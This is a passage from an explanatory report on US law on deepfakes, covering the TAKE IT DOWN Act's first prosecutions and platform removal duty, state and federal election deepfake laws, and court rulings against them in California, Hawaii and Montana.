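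In September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The new crime carries two years for a forgery of an adult, so it cannot account for most of that sentence. Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. His campaign ran from December 2024 to June 2025, and only its last few weeks came after the act became law. Orin Kerr's objection to Sasse's bill, that older laws already cover the worst conduct, would apply to much of this case.

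Two New York cases will test the act better, because the men face no other charge. Prosecutors allege that since May 2025 Cornelius Shannon has published at least 360 albums of deepfake pornography showing about 90 women, and Arturo Hernandez about 113 albums showing about 50. According to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, Shannon's albums drew millions of views and Hernandez's nearly a million. Some of Hernandez's alleged victims were not public figures. Prosecutors announced the charges in May 2026, and each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

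The government has also used the act against websites. In June 2026 it seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. A judge first had to find probable cause that the sites were being used to commit crimes under the act. French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The seizure may be the most useful result of the act so far, since it cut off far more images than the two New York defendants allegedly posted.

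Beck doubts that the act will do as much about the lone classmate or ex-boyfriend. The cases so far involve people who posted for huge audiences or kept harassing their victims after police stepped in, and federal prosecutors have little time to pursue less prolific offenders. Victims of a single image may have to rely on the removal duty or a civil suit instead.

### Platforms since May 2026

Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, and the removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. Before then, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to at least 15 companies. According to The Record, he advised them to give each removal request a tracking number and to let users report an image directly from the post. He also asked them to share "hashes" of the images with two nonprofits that help platforms block them. A hash is a code computed from a file that lets another site recognise an exact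 copy.

These suggestions go further than the statute, which does not require anyone to share hashes. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) also says platforms must remove duplicates within 48 hours, but does not mention that the law requires only reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. A cautious company will probably do what the agency suggests.

The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. It complained that the companies appeared to have no process for removing images from their sites. It did not accuse them of breaking the law by offering the tools, which the act does not ban.

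There is no public sign that the FTC has sued a platform under the act. In September it was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Experts had questioned whether the agency has the resources to enforce the act, according to CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*. The lack of lawsuits could also mean that most large platforms comply, but that is hard to tell without figures on requests and response times.

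### The objections to the removal duty

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative had campaigned for years to make publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime. It welcomed the criminal part of the act but opposed the removal duty because it thought people would misuse the duty and that it might even hurt victims. The Center for Democracy & Technology and EFF also objected to the duty.

Their main complaint is that the removal duty has none of the criminal part's limits. A site must remove an intimate image if it shows an identifiable person who did not consent to its publication. Nobody has to show harm, and the duty has no exception for matters of public concern. In 2021 a Los Angeles judge threw out former congresswoman Katie Hill's claim against the Daily Mail over nude photographs of her, finding that they were relevant to her fitness for office. The removal duty would not apply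 to the newspaper's own website, but it could apply to a voter who posted the same photographs on social media.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also has no specific penalty for a false request. The sender need not swear to it under penalty of perjury, and the site need not tell the person who posted the image or give them a chance to reply. NO FAKES has safeguards of both kinds. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects a site that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, so a site that receives a doubtful request risks a penalty only if it leaves the image up.

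EFF added that the act does not exempt encrypted messaging. A service that cannot read its users' messages cannot easily find the image a request identifies, and might weaken its encryption to comply. Greeno (2025) criticizes the duty more broadly for conflicting with the purposes of Section 230, and argues that a few simple changes could answer the free-speech critics.

The duty could also be enforced selectively. Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, saying nobody got treated worse online. He may have been joking, but the agency that enforces the duty answers to a president who often complains about his media coverage.

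Cruz mainly replied that victims cannot wait. He said Snapchat left the images of Elliston Berry up for about nine months, until his office called the company. He argued that the bill was narrow because it covered only images that look real and required sites to act only on good-faith requests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a memorandum supporting the bill, called it narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

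Berry's case is a strong argument for a deadline, but it doesn't explain why the sponsors left out a penalty for lying or a way to appeal after removal. Neither would have delayed the removal of her images. The claim that the act is narrow is also much more convincing for the crimes than for the removal duty. But the critics have little evidence so far that people are abusing the process, and moderators can recognise intimate images more easily than defamation or an unauthorised replica.

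### Why courts uphold laws on real images

The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana upheld their states' laws on real intimate images between 2019 and 2022. None treated such images as an unprotected category like obscenity or fraud. The Illinois court applied intermediate scrutiny because it saw the law as a privacy rule, like those that protect medical records, while the other three applied strict scrutiny.

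In the Minnesota case, a man had used his former girlfriend's passwords to get sexual images of her and sent one to dozens of people. The court found that the state had a compelling interest in preventing harms such as lost jobs, harassment and suicide. It found the law narrow enough because it covered only intimate images, exempted matters of public interest, and applied only to a defendant who acted intentionally and knew or should have known that the victim expected privacy and had not consented. The court considered civil suits an inadequate alternative because a victim may be unable to afford one and the defendant may be unable to pay.

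The exceptions and mental-state requirements that make these laws harder for prosecutors to use also helped the laws survive in court, because judges could find that they restrict little innocent speech.

### How far the reasoning extends to fakes

Much of this applies to Mei. A fake picture may distress her and endanger her job as much as a real one would, and a deepfake law can have the same limits on content, consent and public concern. But the courts relied heavily on privacy, and a fabricated picture reveals no private fact about her.

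A state could argue instead that the picture tells a damaging lie, as in defamation. This works well if viewers believe the picture is real, but badly if it is labelled as fake, because then it makes no false claim, even though Mei may be just as humiliated. The Supreme Court has been wary of punishing humiliation alone. In 1988 it protected a magazine parody in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother, because no reader would have taken it as fact and Falwell was a public figure. A court could treat Mei's case differently, because she is a private person and a realistic image is more invasive than a printed joke. It would be harder to do so for a labelled sexual deepfake of a senator, who is a public figure like Falwell.

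Cases about children offer the best support for treating fakes like real images. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real child, but it did not decide whether the First Amendment protects images that put a real child's face on another body. Several federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions for such composites because they harm an identifiable child. According to Cole, another appeals panel held in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated abuse images at home if they show no real child. These rulings suggest that an identifiable victim matters more than whether a camera recorded the scene. They are only a partial guide to cases about adults, since courts give states unusual latitude to protect children.

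On this reasoning, courts will probably uphold the crime of publishing a forgery of a private adult, at least if the image is convincing and the defendant knew the person depicted had not consented. These cases offer much less support for the removal duty, because the state courts were reviewing crimes that a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a platform has to delete an image before anyone has proved anything. The New York Sun's *Federal Anti-Abuse Law Championed by Melania Trump Nabs First Convict* predicts a free-speech challenge to the act, but none appears to have reached a ruling yet. A platform facing a penalty would be well placed to bring a challenge. A user whose lawful post was removed might struggle to do so, because the platform could say it had removed the post under its own rules.

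## The first election deepfake laws and the federal bills that did not pass

Consent is the usual test for fake sexual images, but it works poorly for election videos because letting candidates veto every altered clip of themselves would let them block most satire. The first two election deepfake laws, passed in Texas and California in 2019, instead applied to videos intended to mislead and released shortly before an election.

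### Texas and California in 2019

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) has only two short subsections. It punishes anyone who creates a "deep fake video" and causes its publication shortly before an election, intending to injure a candidate or influence the result. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019), by Democrat Marc Berman, is much longer and creates no crime.

| | Texas SB 751 | California AB 730 |
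|---|---|---|
| Media covered | Video | Images, audio and video of a candidate |
| Definition | Appears to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality" | Looks or sounds authentic to a reasonable person, and gives a fundamentally different impression from the original |
| Window before the vote | 30 days | 60 days |
| Mental state | Intent to deceive, plus intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Actual malice, plus intent to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive a voter |
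| Remedy | Criminal: up to a year in jail | Civil: the candidate can seek a court order and damages |
| Exceptions | None | Labelled media, satire and parody, paid broadcasts, news reports that flag the problem |
| Expiry | None | 1 January 2023 |

In Texas, Dana would have committed a crime by faking the bribe video and posting it four days before the vote. Her neighbour Lee would not have committed a crime by sharing the clip, because he didn't make it. In California, the mayor could sue Dana, and could also sue Lee if Lee knew the clip was false and meant to hurt the mayor. The mayor would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Dana would not be liable if the video had displayed the words "This video has been manipulated" throughout, in type at least as large as any other text.

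Both definitions have gaps. The Texas law leaves unclear whether speaking counts as "performing an action". It does cover fakes made without AI, because the final version dropped an earlier requirement that the video be "created with artificial intelligence". California's test compares a fake with "the unaltered, original version". That works for the slowed-down Pelosi video, but if Dana generated her clip from nothing, there is no original.

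The Texas law has no exceptions, but its requirement of intent to deceive makes them less important. A comedian who expects the audience to get the joke does not intend to deceive, and a prominent label would be good evidence of that, though she would have to make this argument as a criminal defendant.

The exceptions in California's law look like responses to the bill's opponents. In July 2019 a lobbyist for the state's broadcasters told senators that the bill would put stations "in extreme jeopardy", Courthouse News (2019) reported. In August the broadcasters, the ACLU, EFF, cable companies and news publishers objected in a joint letter, EFF's *SENATE FLOOR ALERT* (2019), that the bill would make distributors police political speech without knowing what was fake. The final text exempts stations that are paid to air a deceptive advertisement and preserves platforms' Section 230 protection.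 It passed the Senate 29 to 7 and the Assembly 67 to 4, according to LegiScan's *CA AB730* (2019).

### A short window and an expiry date

The pre-election windows target the last-minute fakes that worried Chesney and Citron. They also leave political speech alone for most of the year, which makes a law easier to support and to defend in court. An expiry date lets a doubtful legislator support the law as a trial.

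It is hard to say how many votes either feature won. Texas passed its law without an expiry date, by 31 votes to 0 in the Senate and 141 to 3 in the House. California's AB 730 also suspended an older statute on doctored photographs of candidates in campaign material. That statute had no time window and let any registered voter ask a court to stop publication. It was due to return when AB 730 expired in 2023. Until then, California had less protection against a doctored photograph published in July before a November election than it had before AB 730.

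In 2024, opponents of Dade Phelan, the speaker of the Texas House, mailed voters a doctored picture of him with Nancy Pelosi. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state's deepfake law, SB 751, did not apply because the mailer contained still images and went out just over 30 days before the election. Giovanni Capriglione, who chaired a House committee looking at the issue, suggested that still images could count as video ("What's a video but multiple images played really quickly?"), but few judges would accept that reading of a criminal statute.

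Phelan proposed a labelling law the next year. He told the Texas House it was no different from requiring advertisers to state who paid for their ads, according to Route Fifty's *With AI on the rise, Texas House passes bill requiring more transparency* (2025). The bill exempted broadcasters, internet providers and sign owners. It passed the House but failed in June 2025.

FIRE objected to other new Texas bills, citing Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia congresswoman who speaks through an AI-generated voice because of a progressive disease. Those bills would probably have made it a crime to use that voice in a campaign advertisement, even though the advertisement would have deceived nobody.

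### Few known uses

Houston mayor Sylvester Turner tried to use SB 751 within weeks of its taking effect. In October 2019 he asked the district attorney to investigate his opponent, Tony Buzbee, saying that a Buzbee advertisement contained a fake text message and doctored photographs, according to Click2Houston's *Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee* (2019).

A prosecutor would have had a difficult case. The advertisement was a video, but a fake text message does not obviously show a person performing an action, and still photographs might not either. Turner's complaint does not appear to have led to charges.

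Neither state's law has produced a well-known prosecution or judgment. The laws may have deterred people, but there was also little to deter. Kuckuk (2025), of the National Conference of State Legislatures, told Vermont lawmakers in April of that year that campaigns were still not using deepfakes much.

SB 751 is still in force. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 972* (2022) extended AB 730's expiry date to 1 January 2027. California's broader 2024 laws, which courts later blocked, are separate statutes.

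### From two states to thirty-one

No other state followed until 2023, when Minnesota, Washington and Michigan passed laws. Another 20 did so between January 2024 and May 2025, according to *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for these laws. By August 2026, 31 states had passed them, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). The laws were in effect in 29 of those states and blocked in California and Hawaii.

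There are two main types of law. Prohibitions ban distributing deceptive deepfakes of candidates, usually for a set period before the vote, while disclosure laws allow them if they are labelled. Axios lists prohibitions in Texas, Minnesota and Maryland, and Maryland's applies all year. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* adds Oregon and finds that 90 days is the most common window. AB 730 has features of both types because it bans deceptive media but exempts media that carries a label.

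Most legislatures chose disclosure partly because they doubted a ban would survive in court, according to the R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025). Labels are also familiar, since campaigns already have to say who paid for an advertisement. But Kuckuk said research had not clearly shown that AI labels work, and that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. Campaigns therefore have a reason to avoid AI or, if they are dishonest, to leave off the label.

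Many bills failed even as the idea spread. Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists six in Missouri and three in Kansas, none of which became law. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in 2024, but the state enacted another in 2026. Maryland passed its law in 2026 after bills failed in 2024 and 2025. The experience of these last two states suggests that a failed bill was often followed by a successful one. Public Citizen says every law had support from both parties.

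### The Senate bills

Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a similar bill in Congress, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, in September 2023 with one more senator from each party. It would have banned people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. Like AB 730, it exempted satire and careful news reporting and let the depicted candidate sue, but its ban was not limited to a set period before an election.

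Other bills were narrower. The AI Transparency in Elections Act, from Klobuchar and the Republican Lisa Murkowski, would have required labels on political advertisements that AI had generated or substantially altered. Yvette Clarke, who wrote the 2019 labelling bill, proposed a similar bill in the House. The Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act covered only deceptive AI audio in paid political messages and would have set a penalty of up to two years in prison, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

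The Senate Rules Committee approved the two Klobuchar bills in May 2024, each by nine votes to two. Supporters argued that a fake clip of a presidential candidate crosses state lines immediately and that voters' protection should not depend on where they live. Republican opponents thought the definitions were too broad and could cover ordinary people's unpaid speech. Mitch McConnell said the bills would give politicians another way to take down speech they disliked.

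In July Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass both bills by unanimous consent. Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican who later co-sponsored NO FAKES, objected, and they expired in January 2025. Klobuchar reintroduced the ban that year, but Congress has not passed it. House Democrats told Axios they planned to push election deepfake legislation in 2027 if they won the House.

McConnell's concern has some merit as an objection to the ban. The ban was not limited to a set period before an election, so a candidate could have sued over a clip at any time, and judges would have had to decide what was "materially" deceptive in the middle of a campaign. The concern is a weaker objection to the labelling bill, which would have left every advertisement on the air. Yet both bills stalled at the same stage, and states passed similar wording by huge margins, so the Senate's procedure probably explains the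 failures better than the bills' wording does. Hagerty's objection blocked passage by unanimous consent, and the Democratic leadership never made time for an ordinary vote.

### Two commissions

In 2023 Public Citizen also asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, for a rule stating that an existing federal statute covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The statute forbids candidates and their agents from fraudulently presenting themselves as speaking for an opponent in a damaging way. The commission, whose six seats are split between the parties, deadlocked on the first petition and then agreed to take public comments on a second.

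In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule on AI in campaigns. It instead issued an interpretation that the existing statute on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology someone uses. Sean Cooksey, its Republican chairman, argued that Congress had given the agency no general power over AI in campaigns and that the agency should learn how campaigns used the technology before making rules.

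The FEC's legal position was reasonable. The statute would cover a candidate who faked an opponent's confession and passed it off as the opponent's own message. It would cover groups unconnected to a candidate and private citizens like Dana only in fundraising scams, and no FEC rule could have changed that. Public Citizen could still fairly argue that a rule would have warned campaigns more clearly.

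The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, went further and sought a disclosure rule. Its Democratic chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, announced the plan in May 2024, and the commission formally proposed it that July over Republican dissents. Radio and television stations, along with cable and satellite companies, would have had to ask whether a political advertisement contained AI-generated content and, if it did, disclose that on air and in their public files. The proposal would not have banned such content. Rosenworcel argued that voters had a right to know when an advertisement used it.

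Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, replied that the FCC lacked the authority and should not change the rules so close to an election. He also pointed out that the same advertisement would carry a warning on television but not online, where the FCC could not require one. Cooksey complained that the FCC was intruding on the FEC's jurisdiction.

Carr's objection about online advertising was valid, since a viewer might take the missing label as a sign that the online version of an ad was genuine. The proposal also treated a harmless AI-generated background the same as a fabricated confession. The FCC did not adopt it before the election, and Carr became chairman in January 2025. Federal law still did not regulate AI in political advertising in October 2026, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

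### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The multiple is so large because such spending totaled less than $50,000 in 2024, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising.

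The group's October report counted 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% carried no disclosure, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. That is at least 155 videos. It would be a mistake to read this as a 70% rate of lawbreaking, for several reasons:

- Some places have no rule. AI advertisements aired in Kansas and Missouri, where earlier bills had failed, according to Higginbotham (2026), in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*.
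- Some laws do not cover federal races. Ken Paxton's campaign for the US Senate showed an AI-generated James Talarico, his Democratic opponent, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue. SB 751 applies only to state races, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad*.
- Some advertisements ran too early. Dan Patrick, the Texas lieutenant governor, was running for state office, but his AI attack advertisement appeared over Labor Day weekend, about four weeks before the 30-day window opened, according to the San Antonio Current.
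- Some uses of AI mislead nobody. The 220 videos include ones in which AI merely replaced stock footage of, say, a handshake.

The sampling method could bias the share of advertisements found without labels. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that the researchers found advertisements through news reports, their own monitoring and searches for AI disclaimers. Disclaimer searches favour labelled advertisements, so the true share without labels could be higher. News reports may bias the sample in the opposite direction, because journalists tend to write about undisclosed fakes. The project calls its totals an undercount.

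The figures show that most sponsors will not label AI content voluntarily. In September, 69% of the advertisements the project had found were unlabelled, and these accounted for 78% of the spending, so the practice was not confined to small campaigns. Measuring compliance would require checking each advertisement's race, dates and content against its state's law.

In New York, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, ran a 43-second advertisement in which AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park. Small text said who had paid for it but did not mention AI, although New York law requires that disclosure, according to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026). This was a state race in a state with a labelling law, so the excuses available in Texas or Kansas do not apply. The state Democratic Party complained to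 the Board of Elections in August about Blakeman's use of AI, and Goldin was still reporting on the undisclosed advertisement in late September.

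## Election deepfake laws in court

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it on X without the label. Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded that faking a voice in such an advertisement should be illegal and promised to sign a bill.

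Newsom signed two election deepfake bills on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day. *Kohls v. Bonta* is the fullest test so far of a state's power to regulate such deepfakes.

### Two laws, one for platforms and one for everyone else

AB 2655 would have required large online platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, and to label some other content, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

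AB 2839 applied to people who posted or shared audio or visual media that someone had deliberately created or altered digitally and that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The content also had to be "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to falsely undermine confidence in the result of an election. Anyone who received it could sue for damages and a court order.

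The ban ran from 120 days before an election to as much as 60 days after it, according to the first ruling in Kohls's case (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024). At its widest, that window would have covered 2026 from early February to the end of the year, because the periods around the June primary and the November election overlap. California's 2019 law, AB 730, covered only the last 60 days before an election and let only the candidate sue.

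Others soon joined Kohls. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour, challenged both laws. X and the video platform Rumble challenged AB 2655. The *Kohls v. Bonta* docket in Pollard (2025) shows that Judge John Mendez merged the cases and heard them together on 5 August 2025.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

Mendez ruled against AB 2655 at the end of that hearing. His written order, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), contains almost no reasoning because he had given his reasons aloud, but the clauses he cited make the logic fairly clear.

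Section 230 forbids treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Deciding whether to take a post down is a large part of what a publisher does, so a state that penalises a platform for leaving up a user's deepfake is treating it as the publisher. Another clause of Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws. Mendez also cited the section's protection for services that provide tools for restricting access to content.

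That was enough to decide the case, and judges usually avoid constitutional questions they don't need to answer, so he did not rule on whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. His ruling leaves open whether a government could order platforms to remove election deepfakes if Section 230 did not prevent it. Congress could test this by passing such a law itself, as it did for intimate images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

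The judgment protects only X and Rumble, but a week later California agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) made that agreement binding unless California appeals and a higher court throws out the judgment. Because the law regulates only platforms, the state can now enforce it against practically no one.

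A drafter could have predicted this result. Section 230 had been law for 28 years when California passed AB 2655, and the state's 2019 law had expressly preserved the protection Section 230 gives platforms.

### Content, viewpoint and speaker

The case against AB 2839 took longer. On 29 August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California), Mendez struck the law down on several grounds without a trial. He first addressed the law's criteria for which speech to punish.

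The court found that California's law was content-based because it applied only to media about candidates, officials, ballots and voting machines, and because it separated true content from false. California accepted that strict scrutiny applied, so this finding was not in much doubt.

The finding of viewpoint discrimination was more damaging. Suppose Dana fakes the video of her mayor taking a bribe, and a neighbour who supports him fakes an equally realistic one of him carrying a child out of a flood. Both videos appear four days before the vote, and either could change the result. As Mendez read AB 2839, only Dana had broken the law, because only her video was likely to harm the mayor. A government that punishes false attacks on politicians but permits false praise of them is favouring one side of the argument.

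The law could arguably be read to cover flattering fakes too. It referred to harming the prospects of "a candidate", and a clip that makes the mayor a hero may well hurt the mayor's opponent. But this reading would have made the law even broader, and a court that adopted it would have had to guess how each flattering fake would affect the election.

Like AB 2839, defamation law punishes only damaging falsehoods, and it is not generally regarded as viewpoint discrimination. But AB 2839 went well beyond defamation, so California could not rely on the tradition of defamation law to justify singling them out.

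Finally, the law treated some speakers better than others, and in *Kohls* this counted against it. Candidates could post deceptive media of themselves if they labelled it, broadcasters could air labelled content, and broadcasters and websites were exempt from damages. Kohls had none of these privileges. Allowances like these make a bill much easier to pass. In 2019 broadcasters fought AB 730 until it exempted much of what they do.

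### Why it was neither defamation nor fraud

California argued that AB 2839 resembled laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows. It did borrow one safeguard from defamation, since it covered only people who distributed a deepfake knowing that it was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. That did not save it, because it differed in three other ways:

- It covered content that was only likely to cause harm, whereas defamation law normally deals with harm that has happened.
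- It protected a candidate's "electoral prospects" as well as the candidate's reputation.
- It let almost anyone sue, including people whom the content had not harmed.

The first contrast is slightly overstated, because defamation law sometimes presumes harm. Mendez gave the most weight to the third contrast. If 5,000 people in Dana's town had seen her clip, each of them could have sued her, and could also have sued her neighbour Lee for reposting it if he had the required state of mind. Mendez saw a real risk that people would use such suits to silence opponents, and wrote that the law let almost anyone act as a "censorship czar".

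The comparison with fraud failed because a fraud victim must have relied on the lie and lost something. California answered that voters suffer a real injury when a fake manipulates them into changing their vote. Mendez held that an intent to deceive was not enough under *Alvarez*, the case about a false claim to have received the Medal of Honor.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group that supported California, suggested other comparisons, such as laws against impersonating officials or misusing someone's likeness. But it conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws.

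### The state's evidence and the judge's alternatives

Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The state could cite real examples, such as the robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary in which a fake Joe Biden urged people not to vote. Its expert witness said that political deepfakes can change how people vote, discourage them from voting and weaken trust in the results.

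The law failed because California had not shown that it was the least restrictive way to protect elections. Mendez noted that people could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The state could also pay for public education about AI, set up committees on deceptive election content, or leave the job to fact-checkers and opponents.

California's expert replied that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a government to answer them. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, in which X users add corrections to posts, and to people asking Grok, X's chatbot, to check claims. Mendez found that the state had no substantial evidence that such methods would fail.

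This is the least convincing part of the judgment, because a correction works only if voters see it in time, and neither Community Notes nor Grok was designed for a clip that appears the night before an election. But the state had the burden of proof, so it needed evidence that corrections had come too late in actual elections, and its argument about speed was mostly general.

The judge also suggested three narrower laws:

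- a ban on false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation
- a ban on demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting
- a right to sue limited to candidates whom unprotected false speech has actually harmed.

A law of the first or second kind might have covered the New Hampshire robocalls, depending on exactly what the calls said and what effect they had. California's best example therefore supported a much narrower law than the one the state had passed.

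None of the three kinds of law would do much about Dana's clip, which gives no false information about how to vote and doesn't threaten anyone. The mayor could use the third kind, but he can already sue for defamation, and that suit would probably end long after the election. These laws would therefore do little to help a legislature stop last-minute fakes of candidates.

California also cited *Moody v. NetChoice*, arguing that AB 2839 could lawfully be used against defamation and fraud and that the court had to weigh those uses against the unlawful ones. Mendez answered that there was nothing to weigh, because a law that discriminates by topic or viewpoint does so every time anyone applies it. He relied mainly on a Supreme Court case about viewpoint discrimination in trademark law. It is less clear that this reasoning works for a law that singles out only a topic, so an appeals court might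 have examined this step closely. Mendez added that the law's unlawful uses would outnumber its lawful ones anyway.

### The parody label

AB 2839 allowed satire and parody only with a notice labeling the content as manipulated for that purpose. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found that in many cases the notice would fill the whole screen, because it had to be at least as large as the largest other text on screen.

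The state replied that real satire did not need the exception, because no reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. This was hard to reconcile with its lawyers' 2024 argument that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. When Mendez asked at the 2025 hearing whether the law covered the video, the state's lawyer took no position.

This weakened California's case in two ways. Ordinary people had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' videos for real recordings, so the satirists had good reason to think they needed the label. Comedians also could hardly be expected to know whether AB 2839 covered the video that had prompted it if the state's own lawyer could not say.

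Mendez also found the law vague. He imagined a fake clip in which a candidate calls for open borders. The clip might please the candidate's base and anger everyone else, so nobody could say whether it was likely to harm the candidate's prospects. The vagueness came more from the wording about electoral harm than from the definition of a deepfake. A drafter could remove it by making the law depend on whether the content is false and realistic, rather than on its effect on the campaign.

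California offered to drop the size rule and keep the label requirement. Mendez refused because the remaining rule would have required labels on jokes but not on serious attempts to deceive, which AB 2839 banned outright. He did not have to decide whether requiring a small label on all deceptive election media would be lawful. But he held that strict scrutiny applies when a government makes people add words to noncommercial speech, so such a rule would still be hard to defend in his court.

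### Whom the AB 2839 orders protect

In October 2024, 15 days after Newsom signed AB 2839, Mendez blocked nearly all of it for everyone while the case went on, leaving in place a disclosure rule for audio-only content. The Supreme Court then ruled in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges generally may not block a government policy for people who are not part of the case. Mendez's later final judgment rejects the whole law, including the audio rule, but protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert from enforcement.

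The injunction does not protect a comedian who is not one of the three. It also binds only the attorney general, the secretary of state and those acting with them, whereas AB 2839 let private people sue. In principle, someone could still sue a comedian under the law in a California state court, which would not have to follow Mendez's ruling. The suit would probably fail, but the comedian would first have to pay a lawyer to fight it.

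No appeals court appears to have reviewed either of the California judgments.

### Hawaii's Act 191

The Babylon Bee then challenged a Hawaii law before publishing anything the state might punish. Act 191 of 2024 forbade anyone to "recklessly distribute" materially deceptive media while disregarding the risk of harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The law allowed such media if it carried a disclaimer. The ban applied from February to November of an election year and carried criminal penalties.

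On 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii (2026) struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law. Park found that the law discriminated by content and speaker, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, and that Hawaii had less restrictive options.

That passage of the ruling does not mention viewpoint, and the law's wording may explain why. Act 191 could cover both the clip of the mayor rescuing a child and the clip of the bribe, because either could just as easily change how people vote. Hawaii had largely avoided the imbalance that Mendez criticised in California, but its law still failed. The wording also created a new problem, because nearly all political speech is meant to change how people vote.

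Park's order seems to go further than Mendez's. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, describes it as a permanent injunction against the law.

### Montana's mailers

Montana's milder 2025 law, SB 25, lets people publish election deepfakes if they add a disclaimer. It applies for 60 days before voting, and satire is exempt and needs no label. A sponsor or distributor is liable if they "knew or should have known" that the material was a deepfake, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*.

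Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, runs a political committee called Accountability in State Government, which sent out mailers in 2026 with AI-altered pictures of candidates. Some were shown holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges, to represent legislation they had supported. Another was shown pumping ten-dollar bills from a petrol pump, a reference to a vote on fuel tax, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). The institute represents Bartel and also represented Kohls.

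Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, who opened an investigation in April. Bartel sued in May. On 20 August, the day before a court hearing, Gallus concluded that the mailers were "humorous or outlandish" enough to count as satire, and said he would dismiss the complaints. Bartel's lawyers accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling, and the timing supports the accusation, though they have an interest in making it.

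The exemption for satire did work in the end, but clearing the material took four months, even though the petrol pump, at least, was fairly obviously a cartoon. The primary election was over by then.

On 16 September, Judge Susan Watters ruled that Bartel could continue his case despite the dismissals and was likely to win it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she found that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny.

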